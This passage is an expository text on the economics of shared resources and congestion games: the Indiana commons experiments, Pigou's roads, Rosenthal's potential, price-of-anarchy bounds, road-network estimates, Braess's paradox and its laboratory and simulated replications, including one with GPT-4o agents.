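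When one of the ten users at the optimum raised his use by 0.01, he gained 0.0044 and the group lost 0.0001, so he would refrain only if he gave the total a weight α of more than 44. Had he raised it by 0.001, his gain would have been 449 times the group's loss. For any α, a small enough increase is worth making.

Apt and Schäfer take an infinite selfishness level to mean that cooperation "cannot be achieved through such means". This is true of the exact optimum and misleading about everything short of it. If all users give the total a weight of α, total use in equilibrium is

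(1 + α)/(1 + 1/N + 2α)

With α = 1, each user counts a gain to anyone else as half as important as his own. Ten such users achieve 92 percent of the optimum, compared with 33 percent for ten selfish users. With a hundred users, the figures are 89 percent and 4 percent. No α can remove the temptation to take very slightly too much, but doing so causes very little damage. The selfishness level doesn't distinguish this slight overuse from the ruin of the resource.

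Apt and Schäfer obtain the same infinite level for Cournot competition, a standard model where firms choose how much to produce and each extra unit lowers everyone's price. Its payoffs are those of the commons game in different units, apart from the zero floor. The wasted effort on a fishing ground benefits nobody, but when firms overproduce, they lose profit while their customers pay less. This is why governments usually forbid firms to agree to limit production.

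### Eight users in the laboratory

James Walker, Roy Gardner and Elinor Ostrom brought this game into the laboratory at Indiana University. In a working paper, Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) set out to test Gordon's theory that users look only at average returns and so lose all the rent. Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990) followed with a journal article, *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*, and their design became the standard one.

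Ostrom (1999) describes the baseline version, in which the players could not talk. Eight people played for 20 to 30 rounds. In each round, every player divided 10 or 25 tokens, depending on the session, between two markets. A token in the safe market earned 5 cents. A token in the shared pool earned 23 − 0.25X cents, where X was the number of tokens the group put there. The experimenters did not mention fish or timber, gave the players payoff tables, and told them the group's total after each round.

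Each token in the pool earns 18 − 0.25X cents more than the 5 cents it could have earned elsewhere. This rent falls linearly to zero at 72 tokens, so the game is x_i(1 − X) with 72 tokens as the unit. The optimum is half of 72, or 36 tokens, and in equilibrium each player puts in a ninth of 72, or 8 tokens.

| Tokens in the pool | What this total represents | Return per token | Rent for the group per round |
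|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Social optimum | 14 cents | $3.24 |
| 64 | Nash equilibrium | 7 cents | $1.28 |
| 72 | Gordon's open access | 5 cents | 0 |
| 80 | Every token, if each player has 10 | 3 cents | −$1.60 |
| 200 | Every token, if each player has 25 | −27 cents | −$64.00 |

With eight users, the Nash equilibrium leaves the group 40 percent of the highest possible rent. Ostrom reports that players with 10 tokens came close to this, keeping 37 percent on average. The equilibrium is the same for players with 25 tokens, but they got −3 percent, which is closer to Gordon's complete loss of rent and slightly worse than if they had ignored the pool.

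Although the average matched the prediction, individual players rarely put in 8 tokens. They raised their investments until the return dropped sharply, cut back, and raised them again when the return recovered, so use rose and fell throughout a session. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that players later explained one of their rules of thumb, which was to invest more if a token in the pool had earned over 5 cents in the previous round and less if it had earned under 5. Some players with 10 tokens put in all 10 whenever the return had been over 5 cents.

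This rule is Gordon's theory of how fishermen behave, because it compares the average return with the cost and ignores the marginal return. A group that followed it would keep investing past 64 tokens until the pool held 72. Since everyone reacts at once to last round's return, the group would overshoot and then invest less.

Swings in use lower a group's earnings even when its average use stays the same. A group that puts in 64 tokens every round earns a rent of $1.28 a round. If it alternates between 44 and 84 tokens, it earns $3.08 in one round and loses $2.52 in the next, an average gain of 28 cents. A group whose players have 10 tokens each can't reach 84, and can lose at most $1.60 in a round. Ostrom wrote that no game-theoretic explanation existed for the gap between the 10-token and 25-token sessions. The larger mistakes possible with 25 tokens probably explain part of it, especially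 as those groups did worst in the early rounds and came near the equilibrium only later.

A computer simulation by Peter Deadman, described by Ostrom, supports this reading. In 1997 Deadman programmed artificial players with rules of thumb like those the human players had reported. The pulses appeared again, as did the gap between 10 and 25 tokens, with the simulated groups near the Nash equilibrium at 10 tokens and near zero rent at 25. The results depended on which rules he used, so they show that simple rules can produce the pattern, but not that people follow exactly those rules.

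Later experiments without communication have also found overuse. Ostrom cites one replication with very similar results, and in 2000 Cardenas repeated the main experiments with villagers in rural Colombia, so the findings don't depend on American students. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, let heavy use destroy the pool. Where the equilibrium involved a significant risk of destruction, every group destroyed its pool, usually quickly. Another version had a completely safe equilibrium that gave nearly the best possible rent, but the players didn't settle there. This suggests that a known danger point won't reliably hold users back, at least when they can't talk.

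Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States*, a review written two decades after the first experiments, still concluded that isolated and anonymous people overharvest. Groups that can talk or impose fines behave differently. How well the players understand the game seems to matter little. Apesteguia's *Does information matter in the commons?* (2006) found that people who did not know the payoff function behaved much like people who did. That would be hard to explain if players worked out their best responses, but a player who only checks whether the pool paid more than 5 cents last time doesn't need the payoff function.

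## Congestion games: choosing among crowded resources

The herders and fishermen so far have shared one resource and decided how heavily to use it. Commuters each make one trip to work whatever the others do, but they decide which roads to take, and crowding slows them down. In 1973 the American economist Robert Rosenthal defined the games that fit this case, now called congestion games.

A congestion game has players and resources, such as the stretches of road in a town. Each player picks a bundle of resources, for example the stretches that make up one route from home to the office. Players who live in different places can have different bundles to choose from. Every resource r has a cost c_r(k) that depends only on k, the number of players using it. A player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources in their bundle. The social optimum is now the arrangement with the lowest total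 cost, and the price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's total cost divided by the optimum's.

### Two roads and a thousand drivers

The British economist Arthur Pigou described the best-known example in 1920. In the modern version, 1,000 drivers share the same start and destination, and each can take either of two roads. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it.

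If m other drivers are on the narrow road, a driver who joins them needs (m + 1)/1000 minutes. That is less than 1 unless all 999 others are there, in which case it is exactly 1. The narrow road is never slower and almost always faster, so taking it is weakly dominant. All 1,000 drivers take it, each needs a full minute, and the total is 1,000 minutes. (One driver staying on the wide road is also an equilibrium, but this lowers the total by less than a minute.)

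If x drivers took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the total travel time would be x²/1000 + (1000 − x) minutes. This is lowest when x is 500, at 250 + 500 = 750 minutes. No driver would be worse off than in equilibrium, since those on the wide road would still need 1 minute and the others would need half a minute. But anyone on the wide road could save 0.499 minutes by switching, so the even split won't last unless the drivers pay a toll or take turns.

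The external cost is again the cause. When everybody is on the narrow road, a driver who moved to the wide road would lose no time and save each of the other 999 drivers 0.001 minutes.

Now suppose the wide road takes only 0.6 minutes. The narrow road is faster if fewer than 599 others use it and slower if more than 599 do, so neither road is dominant. Drivers switch to the narrow road until it also takes 0.6 minutes, which happens when 600 drivers use it. Everyone's trip then takes 0.6 minutes, for a total of 600 minutes. The optimum puts 300 drivers on the narrow road, for a total of 90 + 420 = 510 minutes. The table varies the time on the wide road and keeps everything else the same.

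| Time on the wide road | Is the narrow road dominant? | Drivers on it in equilibrium | Drivers on it at the optimum | Equilibrium total | Lowest total | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | 600 | 300 | 600 | 510 | 1.18 |
| 1 | Weakly | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 750 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | Strictly | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 | 937.5 | 1.07 |
| 2 | Strictly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

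Overcrowding can occur without a dominant strategy. When the wide road takes 0.6 minutes, no driver has one, yet twice as many drivers use the narrow road as a planner would send there. The loss is larger than when the wide road takes 1.5 minutes and the narrow road is the best choice whatever the others do. When the wide road takes 2 minutes, the narrow road is still dominant, but this causes no loss because the wide road is so slow that a planner would also send everyone down the narrow one.

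### Rosenthal's potential function

Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each player makes a definite choice instead of choosing at random. His proof attaches a single number to each arrangement of the players. If n_r players use resource r, the number is

Φ = Σ_r Σ_{k=1..n_r} c_r(k)

For a road with three users, this adds up the road's cost with one, two and three users, as if they had arrived one after another and each had incurred the cost at the moment of arrival. Game theorists call Φ a potential.

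Suppose Clara leaves road A, which has n_A users, for road B, which has n_B. The sum for road A loses its last term, c_A(n_A), which was her old cost. The sum for road B gains the term c_B(n_B + 1), which is her new cost. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as her own cost does. The same is true if she switches whole routes, because any stretch on both routes keeps the same number of users.

Every move that helps the player who makes it therefore lowers Φ. Since the players have only finitely many arrangements, Φ can't fall forever. If players move one at a time, and only when they gain by it, they must reach an arrangement where nobody can gain by moving, which is a pure equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later proved a converse, that any game with a potential of this exact kind is equivalent to some congestion game.

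Drivers can keep switching between roads if they all move at once instead of one at a time. Suppose the wide road takes 0.6 minutes and all 1,000 drivers start on it. If they see that the narrow road is empty and all switch to it, the trip takes a full minute, and if they all react to that, they switch back. The players in the Indiana experiments reacted together to the previous round's return, and their use of the pool rose and fell in a similar way.

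The argument does not require crowding to raise costs, so it also covers the herders who chose between adding an animal and holding back. The cost of each choice depended only on how many others made the same choice. Every one of those pastures therefore had an equilibrium, including those that collapsed suddenly. But the argument does require the players to be alike in some respects. Igal Milchtaich showed that if trucks crowd a road more than motorcycles do, and drivers also differ in how much the same crowding costs them, a game with only three players and three roads may have no pure equilibrium.

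Self-interested moves always lower Φ, but they can raise the total delay. When the wide road takes 0.6 minutes, the optimum has 300 drivers on the narrow road, with a total delay of 510 minutes and Φ at about 465. The next driver to switch cuts her own time from 0.6 to 0.301 minutes, so Φ falls by 0.299. She also slows each of the 300 drivers already there by 0.001 minutes, or 0.3 in all, so the total delay rises by 0.001. Each later driver gains less by switching and delays the others more. With 600 drivers on the narrow road, Φ has fallen to about 420 and the total delay has risen to 600 minutes.

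The total delay counts each user's delay once everyone is on the road, while Φ counts only the delay each user meets on arrival. Φ therefore omits the extra delay that later users impose on earlier ones, which drivers also ignore when they choose a road.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

The potential also gives a rough limit on the loss when costs are linear, meaning that c_r(k) = a_r k + b_r, where b_r ≥ 0 is the time on an empty road and a_r ≥ 0 is the delay that each user adds. For such costs, Φ is always between half the total cost and the total cost. The arrangement with the lowest Φ is an equilibrium, and its total cost is at most twice its Φ. Its Φ is no higher than the Φ of the social optimum, which is no higher than the optimum's total cost. So at least one equilibrium costs no more than twice the optimum.

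In 2002, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 when costs are linear and traffic is made up of very many small users, none of whom noticeably affects the others. This limit holds for any number of roads, starting points and destinations. It can't be any lower, because Pigou's two roads reach 4/3.

José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses later gave a short proof, sketched here. Let x_r be the traffic on road r in equilibrium and y_r the traffic at the optimum. Let C(x), the sum of x_r c_r(x_r) over all roads, be the total cost in equilibrium, and let C(y) be the total cost at the optimum.

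Freeze the travel time on every road at its equilibrium level. At those times every driver is already on a quickest route, so rearranging the traffic into the optimal pattern can't reduce the total:

C(x) ≤ Σ_r y_r c_r(x_r)

The right-hand side isn't the true cost of the optimum, because in reality the times change when drivers move. On road r it exceeds the true cost by

y_r [c_r(x_r) − c_r(y_r)] = a_r y_r (x_r − y_r)

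As y_r varies, this traces a hump that peaks at y_r = x_r/2, where its height is a_r x_r²/4. Since a_r x_r is no more than c_r(x_r), the excess is at most a quarter of x_r c_r(x_r), the road's cost in equilibrium. Adding up all the roads gives

C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4

and therefore C(x) ≤ (4/3) C(y).

The proof also shows that the price of anarchy reaches the limit only if the crowded road takes no time when empty and the optimum halves its traffic, as on Pigou's narrow road. Real roads take time even when empty. If that time makes up at least half of the equilibrium travel time on every road, the excess is at most an eighth instead of a quarter, and the price of anarchy is at most 8/7, or about 1.14.

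Losses can be larger on roads where delay rises more steeply with traffic. The formulas in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) give a limit of about 1.63 for quadratic delays and 1.90 for cubic ones. Traffic engineers often use a curve from the US Bureau of Public Roads that rises with the fourth power of traffic, for which the limit is about 2.15. No limit holds for all powers. If Pigou's narrow road took (x/1000)^100 minutes, everyone would still use it and the total would still be 1,000 minutes. Moving only 50 drivers to the wide road would cut the total to about 56 minutes.

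Small groups can do worse than crowds. In 2005 George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias, and separately Baruch Awerbuch, Yossi Azar and Amir Epstein, proved that with linear costs and a finite number of equal users the price of anarchy is at most 5/2, and that some games reach it. (When some users add more to the crowding than others, the limit is about 2.62.)

Consider a game with three firms and six machines, in which each firm can do its work with either of two sets of machines. A job on a machine takes as many minutes as there are firms using it. In this game, the total time in the worst equilibrium is 5/2 times the minimum possible.

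| | Short set | Long set |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | G1, H1 | G2, H2, H3 |
| **Firm 2** | G2, H2 | G3, H3, H1 |
| **Firm 3** | G3, H3 | G1, H1, H2 |

If all three firms choose their short sets, no machine has more than one user, so each firm needs 2 minutes and the total is 6. If all three choose their long sets, each G machine has one user and each H machine has two, so each firm needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes and the total is 15. Yet no firm gains by switching alone. If Firm 1 switched to its short set, it would be the second user of G1 and the third user of H1, so it would still need 2 + 3 = 5 minutes.

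The firms are stuck in the bad arrangement because each is large enough to crowd the machines it would move to. If each firm were split into a thousand small ones, one small firm could move to the short set and need only about 3 minutes, so the bad arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. The good arrangement is also an equilibrium, since a firm that left it while the others stayed would need 6 minutes instead of 2. In the terms used for the pasture, this is an assurance game, and the figure of 5/2 describes its worse equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also showed that the total time in the best equilibrium of any such game is at most 1.6 times the optimum.

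With very many small users, every equilibrium has the same total cost, so users cannot get stuck in a worse one. But this assumes that every driver finds the fastest route. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) examines what happens if drivers accept slightly slower routes. One example places ten copies of Pigou's pair of roads end to end. In equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road each time and needs 10 minutes. If each driver instead takes the wide road once, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each pair, everyone needs 9.1 minutes, while a driver who used only narrow roads would need 9. By accepting a route about 1 percent slower than the fastest, drivers would all arrive 9 percent sooner than in equilibrium. In other networks, equally small departures can make the total worse by a similar amount. With linear costs,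 a tolerance of 1 percent can raise or lower the total by up to about 10 percent.

### Why the loss is bounded here and not on the commons

The price of anarchy on a single commons grows without limit, reaching roughly a quarter of the number of users. In a road network with linear costs, it is at most 4/3 or 5/2, depending on the model. Most of this difference comes from how the ratio is calculated, so it doesn't show that traffic is a much milder problem.

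A driver on Pigou's narrow road saves 1 − x/1000 minutes compared with the wide road. That is the return 1 − X from the commons game, with 1,000 drivers as the unit. At the optimum, the drivers save 250 minutes between them. In equilibrium they save nothing, so the whole rent of the narrow road is gone, as in Gordon's fishery. The same happens when the wide road takes 0.6 minutes, since 600 minutes is exactly what the drivers would need if the narrow road did not exist. (On other networks, an extra road can even make every driver slower.)

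Suppose ten firms each run 100 of the 1,000 cars and each wants to keep its total time low. Each firm then plays the commons game for ten users and sends about 91 of its cars down the narrow road. The price of anarchy is 3.0 when measured by time saved, as in the commons table, and 1.22 (917 minutes divided by 750) when measured by time spent.

The time measure gives a low figure because the number of trips is fixed and every trip takes time, even at the optimum. The wide road also caps travel time at a minute, since nobody stays on the narrow road once it takes longer than that. Staying in port is the fishery's equivalent of the wide road, but it is worth nothing, so the ratio compares the largest possible surplus with the surplus that remains under competition. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that shifting or rescaling people's costs can change the price of anarchy even though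 the equilibrium and the optimum stay the same. If all of Pigou's drivers first had to spend 9 minutes reaching the junction, the price of anarchy would drop from 1.33 to 1.03, but they would still waste 250 minutes.

Commons and congestion games do differ in how much use one person will add. A herdsman can respond to open grass by adding ten animals, but a commuter won't respond to an open road by making ten trips to work. The bounds of 4/3 and 5/2 assume a fixed number of trips, so they don't cover people who would have stayed at home if the roads had been slower.

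### When self-interested drivers already do best

One more driver on a road with traffic x and travel time c(x) adds c(x) + x c′(x) to the total travel time, where c′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. The first term is the driver's own time and the second is the delay the driver causes others. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* that the optimal traffic pattern is the equilibrium drivers would reach if each of them counted both terms when choosing a route. So if c(x) + x c′(x) is the same multiple of c(x) on every road, drivers who consider only their own time still choose the optimal pattern.

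Drivers' own choices minimize total travel time when every road's travel time has the form a_r x^p with the same power p, because the total time an extra driver adds, including delays to others, is then always p + 1 times that driver's own travel time. For example, suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, one taking x/1000 minutes and the other 2x/1000, where x is the number of drivers on that road. They settle with 667 on the faster road and 333 on the slower, where both take about 0.667 minutes, and no other split gives a lower total. Pigou's roads don't meet the condition because one has a constant travel time and the other's rises in proportion to traffic.

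Selfish routing can also add proportionally little travel time when traffic is very light or very heavy. With up to 500 drivers, Pigou's wide road is empty in both the optimum and the equilibrium. With 1,000 drivers, the price of anarchy reaches 1.33. With 10,000, selfish routing still wastes 250 minutes, but total travel time is 10,000 minutes, so the price of anarchy is only 1.03. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic on any network where the costs are polynomials (sums of powers of the traffic). It also gives a network of three roads, with less common cost curves, on which the price of anarchy stays above 1 at every level of traffic. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that the gap between selfish and optimal routing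 tends to be largest at intermediate traffic levels.

### Estimates from real roads

*Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) notes that a price of anarchy of 2 would mean the average commuter could travel twice as fast under coordinated routing. Its models incorporate a regularity of real traffic that rules out networks like Pigou's. Most estimates for actual cities are far below 2, but the estimates and the methods used to produce them vary a good deal.

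Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, computed the equilibrium and the optimum for five road networks. They took the roads and trips from a public collection that traffic researchers use for testing, and assumed standard delay curves. The equilibrium was worse than the optimum by 1 percent in Anaheim, the smallest gap, and 4 percent in Sioux Falls, the largest. In Barcelona the gap was 3 percent, or 670 hours of driving a day. But for 17.5 percent of the pairs of starting points and destinations there, the average trip would take longer in the optimum than in equilibrium.

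The most recent estimate from measured traffic is even lower. Roocroft, Punzo and Ramli (2025), in *System optimal routing and distribution of benefits on national road networks*, used readings from about 7,000 sensor sites on England's motorways and other major roads from September 2018 to August 2019. They fitted delay curves to the readings, inferred how many people travelled between each pair of junctions, and computed the equilibrium and optimal traffic patterns for weekday mornings, middays and evenings. The price of anarchy was between 1.0011 and 1.0015. On weekday mornings, optimal routing would have saved 135 hours of travel time out of nearly 88,000.

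They explain this partly by the long distances, because driving an empty motorway takes far more time than rerouting can save. One would expect this from the proof of the 4/3 bound. In their model, 90 of the 278 stretches have no alternative route, and traffic is averaged over several hours, which flattens the peaks. Around Birmingham, where drivers have more choice, the figure was between 1.015 and 1.026. The model's total travel time was 5 to 11 percent below the observed total, an error far larger than the gain it estimates. Some of this error should cancel out because both patterns come from the same model, but the third decimal place means little.

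Earlier estimates were higher. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used data from a national project in Singapore in which students carried sensors for a week. They divided the total time of the students' morning trips to school by the total time Google Directions gave for the same trips. The ratio was 1.11 with Google's heavy-traffic times and 1.22 with its light-traffic times. For students who went by car, the ratios were 1.40 and 1.94, and for those on public transport they were about 1.

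Comparing recorded times with the best times possible in that morning's traffic is of little use for estimating the price of anarchy. In an exact equilibrium, nobody could have travelled faster in that traffic, so the ratio would be 1 however overcrowded the roads were. The figure of 1.40 therefore mostly reflects drivers who did not take the fastest route or who stopped on the way. The comparison with light traffic is more useful, because no routing plan is likely to do much better than nearly empty roads. It suggests that the students who travelled by car spent at most about twice as long as they would have under the best plan.

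The highest estimate comes from Zhang and colleagues. They had average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 stretches of road in Eastern Massachusetts. They used these to infer traffic volumes, estimate a delay curve and the number of trips, and compute the price of anarchy for evening traffic on each day of April. It averaged about 1.5 and exceeded 2.2 on some days.

That is hard to reconcile with the later work. The five networks that Hoffmann and colleagues studied include one of Eastern Massachusetts, and none of the five had a gap of more than 4 percent. The difference may come partly from the delay curve, because Zhang and colleagues estimated their own and thought the standard one less accurate. But they calculated traffic volumes from speeds with a simple formula whose accuracy they call limited, and they describe all their figures as only estimates. Their daily results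 for one network also showed no obvious correlation with those for a larger network that contained it. They attribute this to the extra routes, though errors in the estimates could also explain it. The figure of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that coordinated routing could save a third of the time people spend driving.

Other studies used real road maps with invented traffic. In 2008 Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong varied the traffic between one pair of points in Boston, New York and London and found values of up to 1.30. According to a table in Roocroft and colleagues, later work of this kind found 1.06 to 1.09 for Santiago, Anaheim and Chicago, and about 1 for Beijing. Researchers who study a single pair of points can pick the level of traffic at which the loss is greatest, but a whole city is unlikely to reach such a level on all its roads at once.

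Traffic can be heavily congested even when the price of anarchy is close to 1. If Pigou's wide road did not exist, all 1,000 drivers would take the narrow one, and the price of anarchy would be exactly 1 because there would be no better way to route them. Roocroft and colleagues found that some of the largest external costs on England's major roads occur on stretches with no alternative route, where each extra driver slows down many others. Those delays would shrink only if some people travelled at another time or stayed at home, and estimates that hold the number of trips fixed leave out that saving.

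## How an extra road can make every driver slower

In equilibrium, Pigou's narrow road neither helps nor harms the drivers. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess constructed a small network in which adding a road makes every driver's trip take longer, even though the number of drivers stays the same and nobody has to use the new road. This effect is called Braess's paradox.

### Eighteen drivers and a free link

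*Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes a version that several laboratory studies have used. Eighteen drivers travel from O to D, either through A or through B. The link from O to A is narrow and costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it. The link from A to D is wide and always costs 210. On the other route the wide link comes first, so O to B costs 210 and B to D costs 10 times the number of drivers on it.

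In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and each has a travel time of 90 + 210 = 300. A driver who switched would be the tenth on the other narrow link and would have a travel time of 310.

Adding a one-way link from A to B with zero cost joins the two narrow links into a third route. From A, the wide link to D costs 210, while going through B and taking the narrow link costs at most 180, even with all 18 drivers on it. Reaching B by the wide link also costs 210, while going through A costs at most 180. The new route is therefore a dominant strategy, because its cost is at least 30 lower than that of either old route whatever the other drivers do. All 18 drivers take it, and each has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360. A driver who switched back to an old route alone would have a cost of 390.

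The first few drivers to take the shortcut do not raise the group's total cost. If nine are on each route and one moves to the shortcut, his cost drops from 300 to 190, while the cost to each of the nine drivers on the other narrow link rises by 10, so the group gains 20. The total is lowest with two to four drivers on the shortcut, but it is then only 40 below the original 5,400. The last driver to join lowers his own cost by 30 and raises the combined cost of the other seventeen by 170. The new link has turned a harmless choice between two routes into a many-person prisoner's dilemma, like the one on the pasture.

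### Why the paradox needs a middling amount of traffic

With n drivers and no link, each driver's travel time is 5n + 210. With the link and up to 21 drivers, everyone takes the shortcut and each trip takes 20n. This is longer only if n is above 14, so the link shortens trips when there are fewer than 14 drivers.

| Drivers | Cost to each without the link | Cost to each with the link | Drivers on the shortcut |
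|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 200 | 10 |
| 14 | 280 | 280 | 14 |
| 18 | 300 | 360 | 18 |
| 20 | 310 | 400 | 20 |
| 24 | 330 | 400–420 | 16–18 |
| 40 | 410 | 410–420 | 0–2 |
| 42 | 420 | 420 | 0 |

Above 21 drivers, the shortcut is no longer a dominant strategy, because a narrow link can then be slower than a wide one. Drivers take the shortcut only until each narrow link has 20 or 21 users. With 24 drivers, everyone is still 70 to 90 worse off than without the shortcut, so the paradox does not require a dominant strategy. With 42 drivers, the two old routes already put 21 drivers on each narrow link, so the shortcut saves no one any time and stays empty.

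Anna Nagurney generalized this last step in *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (2010), proving that on any network with the paradox, enough extra traffic leaves the new route unused. Drivers' trips don't get faster, though, because at 42 the trip takes as long without the link as it ever did with it.

Braess's own example also lacks a dominant strategy. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) works through it with six units of traffic. With two routes, each driver's travel time is 83. After the new road opens, traffic spreads evenly over three routes and each driver's travel time rises to 92. If everyone took the new route, the travel time would be 136, and a driver who switched to one of the old routes would take about 110. In 1997 Pas and Principio calculated that the paradox occurs in this network when traffic is between 2.58 and 8.89 units.

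The price of anarchy limits how much harm a new road can do. A planner could leave the road empty, so the total cost at the new optimum is no higher than at the old equilibrium. With linear costs and very many small users, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, so a new road can raise the total cost by at most a third. In the laboratory network with 20 drivers, the added link raises it by 29 percent, close to this limit.

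All of these figures are for a fixed number of trips. Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, lets people stay at home when travel becomes too costly. In his main example on Braess's network, the new road raises the cost of a trip from 70.14 to 80.00, and traffic falls from 3.66 to 3.33 units. He then varied how much people would pay to travel, and found that the road raised the cost in 97 of 143 cases. These cases all use one network, which Braess designed to show the paradox, so they are not evidence of how many real roads behave this way.

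Theorists have found the paradox to be common in other networks too. In 1983 Steinberg and Zangwill concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, it is about as likely to occur as not. In 2006 Valiant and Roughgarden found that in random networks with random linear travel-time functions, the chance that removing some roads would speed up travel approached certainty as the networks grew. However, real road networks are not random, and planners don't add roads at random.

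### The paradox in the laboratory

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) reports the standard experiment. In the first study, six groups of 18 American students played the game above for money. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and the other three played in the reverse order. After each round, the players learned how many had taken each route and what they had earned.

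Without the link, the two routes carried 9.02 and 8.98 drivers on average. With it, an average of 14.82 of the 18 drivers took the shortcut over the 40 rounds, and by the last round every player in all six groups did. The order in which groups played with and without the link made no difference, so even players who had earned more without the link ended up taking it. Players learned the dominant strategy, so the experiment does not support the idea that people learn from experience to avoid the trap.

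In Hong Kong, Rapoport, Mak and Zwick (2006) tested groups of 10, 20 and 40. The added link does harm only within a range of group sizes, and 10 is below that range, 20 is inside it and 40 is almost at its top. All twelve groups of 20 converged on the shortcut, although they could have doubled their equilibrium earnings, from 90 points a round to 180, by splitting evenly between the old routes.

Aoki and colleagues ran the 18-player game with 144 Japanese students. In their control groups, the average payoff fell from 95.54 points a round without the link to 46.51 with it, compared with predictions of 100 and 40. A few players avoided the link until the end, so the groups earned more than predicted when it was available. All 144 players did better without the link.

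Before trying the link, 20 of the 36 students in the control groups wanted it. After 40 rounds of using it, only one did. Players who would have voted to close the link still used it while it was open, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. Prior commitment slightly weakened the effect of experience, since six of 36 players still wanted the link when they believed their group had chosen it and agreed to pay for it.

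The first experiments may have been easy for players because they offered only three routes. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, tested a larger network with 180 students at the University of Arizona, again in groups of 18. The network had four routes before the researchers added two free links. In equilibrium, everyone then switches from the old routes to two new ones, and each player's cost rises from 190 to 240. Neither new route is dominant, because either would be very slow if all 18 players took it.

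Five groups learned everyone's choices after each round, and the other five learned only how crowded their own route was. In the last ten of 60 rounds, an average of 15.8 players used the new routes in the fully informed groups and 14.9 in the others. Both averages had moved clearly towards the predicted 18 but had not reached it.

| Average payoff per round | Without the new links | With the new links |
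|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 100 | 50 |
| Groups that saw everyone's choices | 91.0 | 56.6 |
| Groups that saw only their own route | 93.5 | 62.9 |

The less informed players earned 11 percent more with the links because they were slower to find the new routes. Real drivers know even less, without the formula for each road, so they may also take longer to adopt the routes that leave everyone worse off.

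Other experiments have found weaker effects. Gisches and Rapoport include in this group Aoki's study, a 2008 study, the second experiment of Rapoport and colleagues (which used a different network), and *Network architecture and traffic flows* by Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009). In the last of these, payoffs fell as predicted, but traffic departed from equilibrium in systematic ways. A simple model in which players repeat choices that have paid well reproduced this pattern. All of these studies found a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, but they differ on how completely people reach the equilibrium.

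### Language models, learning programs and ants

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, repeated Rapoport's game with 18 copies of GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The copies played 40 rounds, using slightly adapted versions of the human players' instructions. The model has no memory between rounds, so the researchers had to include the history in each prompt, and they tried eight ways of doing so.

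The average number of copies on the shortcut ranged from 4.74 to 17.71 out of 18, depending only on how the prompt presented past rounds. The lowest average came from a full transcript of everyone's choices and the model's own payoffs. The highest came from a short summary of the model's own choices and its "regret", meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route. People averaged 14.82. A summary of the model's own choices and payoffs produced the closest average to theirs, 15.90.

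The two-route game suggests that the figure of 4.74 does not reflect restraint. Copies with a full transcript coordinated badly in that game, crowding onto the same route and leaving only about 15 percent of them on the emptier one, when an even split would have been best. A prompt that reports regret also gives away much of the answer, because regret on an old route shows the player that another route was better. The experiment shows that a simulated driver's behaviour can depend more on the prompt than on the road network. It is poor evidence about human drivers, and because it used one model that newer ones have long overtaken, it is limited evidence about language models too.

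*Games with Rational and Herding Players*, a theoretical paper by Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), models a mix of drivers who choose their best route and drivers who follow the majority. In its example, Braess's paradox occurs under a wider range of conditions than when all drivers choose their best route. But a new road can help if someone can steer the followers.

Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, study who loses from a new road. They simulated 200 commuters, 100 from each of two starting points. Each commuter keeps a running estimate of every route's travel time, usually takes the route that looks fastest, and sometimes tries another. The commuter's learning rate sets how much one trip changes the estimate. The researchers ran each simulation 40 times, for 10,000 rounds each time.

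They report that the new link raises total travel time in equilibrium from 300 to 400. When all the commuters learned at the same rate, the total settled between these two figures, and trips from both starting points took about equally long. When commuters from one starting point learned faster, they had shorter trips after the link opened, and the gap did not close. It was widest when they learned five times as fast as the others. Average efficiency was much the same whether or not the learning rates differed, so a planner who looked only at total travel time would miss the gap.

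The road costs printed in the paper give a total of about 400 even without the link, so the simulation may have used other costs. The same researchers also modelled the Amsterdam metro, where new lines lower the equilibrium cost and there is no paradox. Unequal learning still left some groups worse off, in some cases permanently. The researchers treat fast learning as a stand-in for money, time and information, citing research that poorer people explore less. The simulation shows what would follow if that were true of commuting, but does not test whether it is.

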